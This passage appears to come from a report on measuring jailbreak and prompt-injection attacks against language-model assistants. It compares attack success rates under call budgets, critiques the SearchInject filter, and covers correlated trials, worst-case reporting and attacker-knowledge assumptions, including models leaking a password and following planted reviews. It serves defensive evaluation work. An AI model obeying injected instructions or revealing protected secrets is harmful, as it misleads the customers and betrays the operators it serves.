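An attacker with feedback becomes more successful with practice, so two attacks are comparable only if they have the same number of attempts. He, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Fair ASR*, tested 11 jailbreak methods on this basis. They limited the number of calls to the target model to a budget *B* and calculated

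ASR@B = (1/n) Σᵢ max_{b≤B} g(i, b)

where *n* is the number of harmful requests and g(i, b) is 1 if the *b*-th attempt at request *i* succeeds and 0 otherwise. A request therefore counts as a success if any of the first *B* attempts works.

Which attack succeeded more often depended on the number of calls allowed and on the target model. On Llama-3.1-8B, TAP, which uses a language model to refine its attacks, succeeded on 60.5% of requests within five calls, while Best-of-N, which makes random changes to the request and tries again, succeeded on 43.5%. With 100 calls, Best-of-N led by 96.0% to 91.5%. On GPT-4o, TAP still led at 100 calls, by 85.0% to 54.5%.

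He and colleagues counted calls to the attacker's own model separately from calls to the target, because the two face different constraints. Calls to the target, for example, can trigger rate limits or get an account suspended. A test of planted documents should also count the texts the attacker inserts separately from the questions the attacker asks. The shop might not notice someone asking about returns 50 times, but would probably notice 50 edits to the same review.

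A short test can also miss a weakness entirely. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) reports 500-round campaigns of attacks typed directly into an assistant. The strongest defences that relied on the model's own behaviour held out for 247 to 277 rounds before failing, so a 200-round test would have found no breach in them. A filter on the assistant's output let nothing through in 15,000 attacks.

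ASR@B measures how often an attacker finds a text that works, not the share of customers that text will mislead. To estimate that share, the testers still have to freeze the winning text and try it on new customers' questions.

### Reading one defence's claims

*SearchInject* (Zhou, Jing and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter of the same name unusually openly, and the filter is a good example of how much a headline result can leave out. It scores each retrieved page for relevance, signs of search manipulation and resemblance to an instruction, then withholds pages above a threshold and replaces them with the next pages in the ranking.

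With BM25 as the retriever, the share of malicious pages that reached the top ten fell from 94.1% to 15.8%. The reductions were similar with two other retrievers, and the ranking of legitimate pages hardly changed. The table shows what these results cover.

| Part of the test | What the researchers did |
|---|---|
| Questions | Used 300 that played no part in development |
| Injected instructions | Used 13 categories not seen in development |
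| Retriever | Tried BM25, latent semantic analysis and a mixture, but no modern embedding model |
| Construction of the malicious pages | Tried four methods, all seen in development |
| Document collection | Kept to one set of 5,183 scientific abstracts |
| Filter threshold | Fixed it before the test |
| Attacker | Wrote the pages in advance and never adapted them |
| Answering model | Left it out of the main test |

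The result is therefore about retrieval. In a follow-up, the researchers gave 104 malicious pages to two small models under two prompts. The filter removed 83 of the pages. But even without the filter, the researchers couldn't confirm that either model had followed an injected instruction, so the follow-up doesn't show that the filter makes answers safer.

The remaining 15% also isn't spread evenly over the attacks. With the mixed retriever, half the pages still got through when the injected instruction looked like an ordinary question about sentiment. An attacker who learned this would write all their instructions that way, so the filter's average might be a poor guide to its performance. Zhou and colleagues point out that they didn't test an attacker who knew about the defence.

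SearchInject fills part of the grid's blind row, for three retrievers on one collection. The shop could reasonably conclude that the filter removes many crude malicious pages. It would need its own tests to find out whether the filter works on short reviews, with its own embedding model, or against a false claim about returns.

### Twenty configurations are only twenty

Zhou and colleagues tested each of 300 questions with four kinds of malicious page, giving 1,200 results per retriever. A question that is easy to attack with one kind of page may be easy to attack with the others, so the researchers averaged the four results for each question and treated the data as 300 observations. For BM25, exposure fell by 78 percentage points, with a deliberately cautious 95% interval of 63 to 94.

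Trials that share a configuration are related in the same way. If the shop's system prompt makes the model distrust reviews, this affects every trial under that prompt. Suppose testers try *K* configurations with *m* trials each, and let *r* be the correlation between two trials under the same configuration. The number of independent trials that would give the same precision is

N_eff = K·m / (1 + (m − 1)·r)

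If testers run 100 trials on each of 20 configurations, and results within a configuration have a correlation of 0.2, the 2,000 trials provide about as much information as 96 independent trials. Running 1,000 trials per configuration would raise this only to about 100. Spreading the same 2,000 trials over 40 configurations would raise it to about 185, so testers usually learn more from testing a new configuration than from repeating an old one.

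The effect appears in real data from Jain and colleagues, who replayed each successful attack several times and calculated an interval that allowed for the repetition. For attacks moved to a different model, the interval was 7.3% to 17.2%. Treating all 372 trials as independent would have given roughly 8.5% to 15.1%, which is a third narrower.

Clean results are where this mistake is most dangerous. Suppose the testers draw 20 configurations at random and the attacker breaches none of them. If a share *p* of all configurations is vulnerable, the chance of this result is (1 − p)²⁰. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance is 5%:

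p = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 13.9%

So about one configuration in seven could still be vulnerable. The testers would need 59 configurations without a breach to bring the bound below 5%, and 299 to bring it below 1%. If they ran 100 trials on each of the 20 and treated all 2,000 as independent, they would calculate an upper bound of 0.15% on the ASR. But if one configuration in ten were completely defenceless, the true average ASR would be 10%, and there would still be a 12% chance that the sample of 20 contained none of the defenceless ones.

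The calculation also assumes that the testers would notice a breach. If an attack works 5% of the time under some configuration, ten trials will miss it about 60% of the time, and it takes 59 trials to bring that chance below 5%. The calculation also applies only to the population from which the testers drew their sample. A vendor can sample from its customers' settings, but academic researchers have no list of those settings. If they pick 20 convenient configurations by hand, the bound doesn't apply.

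### Mean, worst case or every configuration

Suppose one filter leaves an ASR of 10% under each of 20 configurations, while another leaves 0% under 18 of them and 100% under the other two. Both average 10%. A vendor with thousands of similar customers would expect the same total harm from either, but the second filter could protect a single shop completely or not at all.

The worst case shows this difference, but it tends to rise as testers add configurations, so a thorough test can make a defence look worse than a careless test would. Chance also inflates the highest measured rate. If the true ASR were 10% under all 20 configurations and the testers ran 50 trials on each, the highest measured rate would typically be about 18%. Testers should therefore rerun the worst configuration with new trials before drawing conclusions from it.

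Jain and colleagues compared three models across several scenarios. Claude Opus 4.6 had the lowest average failure rate but was the worst at protecting a password. In a larger follow-up, Opus revealed the password in 38 of 60 trials, compared with 14 for GPT-5.4 and 12 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. In a scenario with forged reviewer scores, Gemini failed in 47 of 60 trials and Opus in none. A shop that chose a model by its average failure rate could easily pick the wrong one for its purpose.

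Across the real system prompts that Cui and colleagues tested, the mean attack success rate was 32.04%, but the rate for the most vulnerable prompt was 65.95%. A developer who looks only at the mean might underestimate the risk by about half.

The most useful report gives the result for every configuration, with the number of trials and the rate without the defence. Readers can then calculate the mean with their own weights, find the worst case, or look for the configuration closest to theirs. If space is short, the mean, the worst retested result and the share of configurations above a stated limit would preserve most of this information.

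### Should every test assume a fully informed attacker?

Nasr and colleagues argue that a defence should be judged by how it performs against the strongest possible attacker. Their position follows Kerckhoffs' principle, and there are also practical reasons for it. Fixed test sets contain past attacks, and designers can tune a defence to them without making it any safer. A defence that withstands a well-run test in which the attacker has full knowledge should also withstand less informed attackers, so the operator doesn't have to guess what attackers know.

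In *Taxonomy, Evaluation and Exploitation of IPI-Centric LLM Agent Defense Frameworks*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue, by contrast, that attackers of real agents usually have little computing power and know little about the target, so fixed templates are their most practical option. Their main tests therefore assume an attacker with no prior knowledge of the agent. The injections found on the public web fit this description, since nearly all came from a few dozen simple templates.

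If the shop considered only fully informed attacks, it might reject a cheap filter that stops most of these templates. Nasr and colleagues themselves accept that detectors can be useful against unsophisticated attackers. The shop also can't tell from a 95% success rate whether the attack took one review or thousands of queries with access to the detector's scores. It might spend its security budget defending against an attack that nobody can currently carry out against it, and remain open to easy ones.

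Chen, Li and colleagues attacked two defence combinations with knowledge of the defences, and the attack success rate (ASR) was 8.0% against both. But one combination completed only 5.0% of ordinary tasks, while the other completed 77.5% and had let through 0.4% of the fixed attacks. An operator could hardly tell from the worst-case ASR alone that only one of them was usable.

Impractical attacks can quickly become practical. The attacker in *PIArena* was a model small enough to run on an ordinary computer, and it raised the attack success rate against PISanitizer from 4% to 86% without any knowledge of how the defence worked. Ji and colleagues also designed attacks for particular weaknesses, which raised success rates against some defences four- or nearly fivefold. An operator who tests only against today's typical attacker may have to start again as soon as someone publishes a better tool.

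Which test result to rely on should depend on what a successful attack could do. If the shop wants its assistant to issue refunds or read customers' addresses, it should base that decision on the test with a fully informed attacker, because one leak or one skilled attacker could cause serious damage. For a wrong answer about the return period, which staff can correct at the service desk, the results for blind attackers and practising customers are a better guide to how much protection is worth buying.
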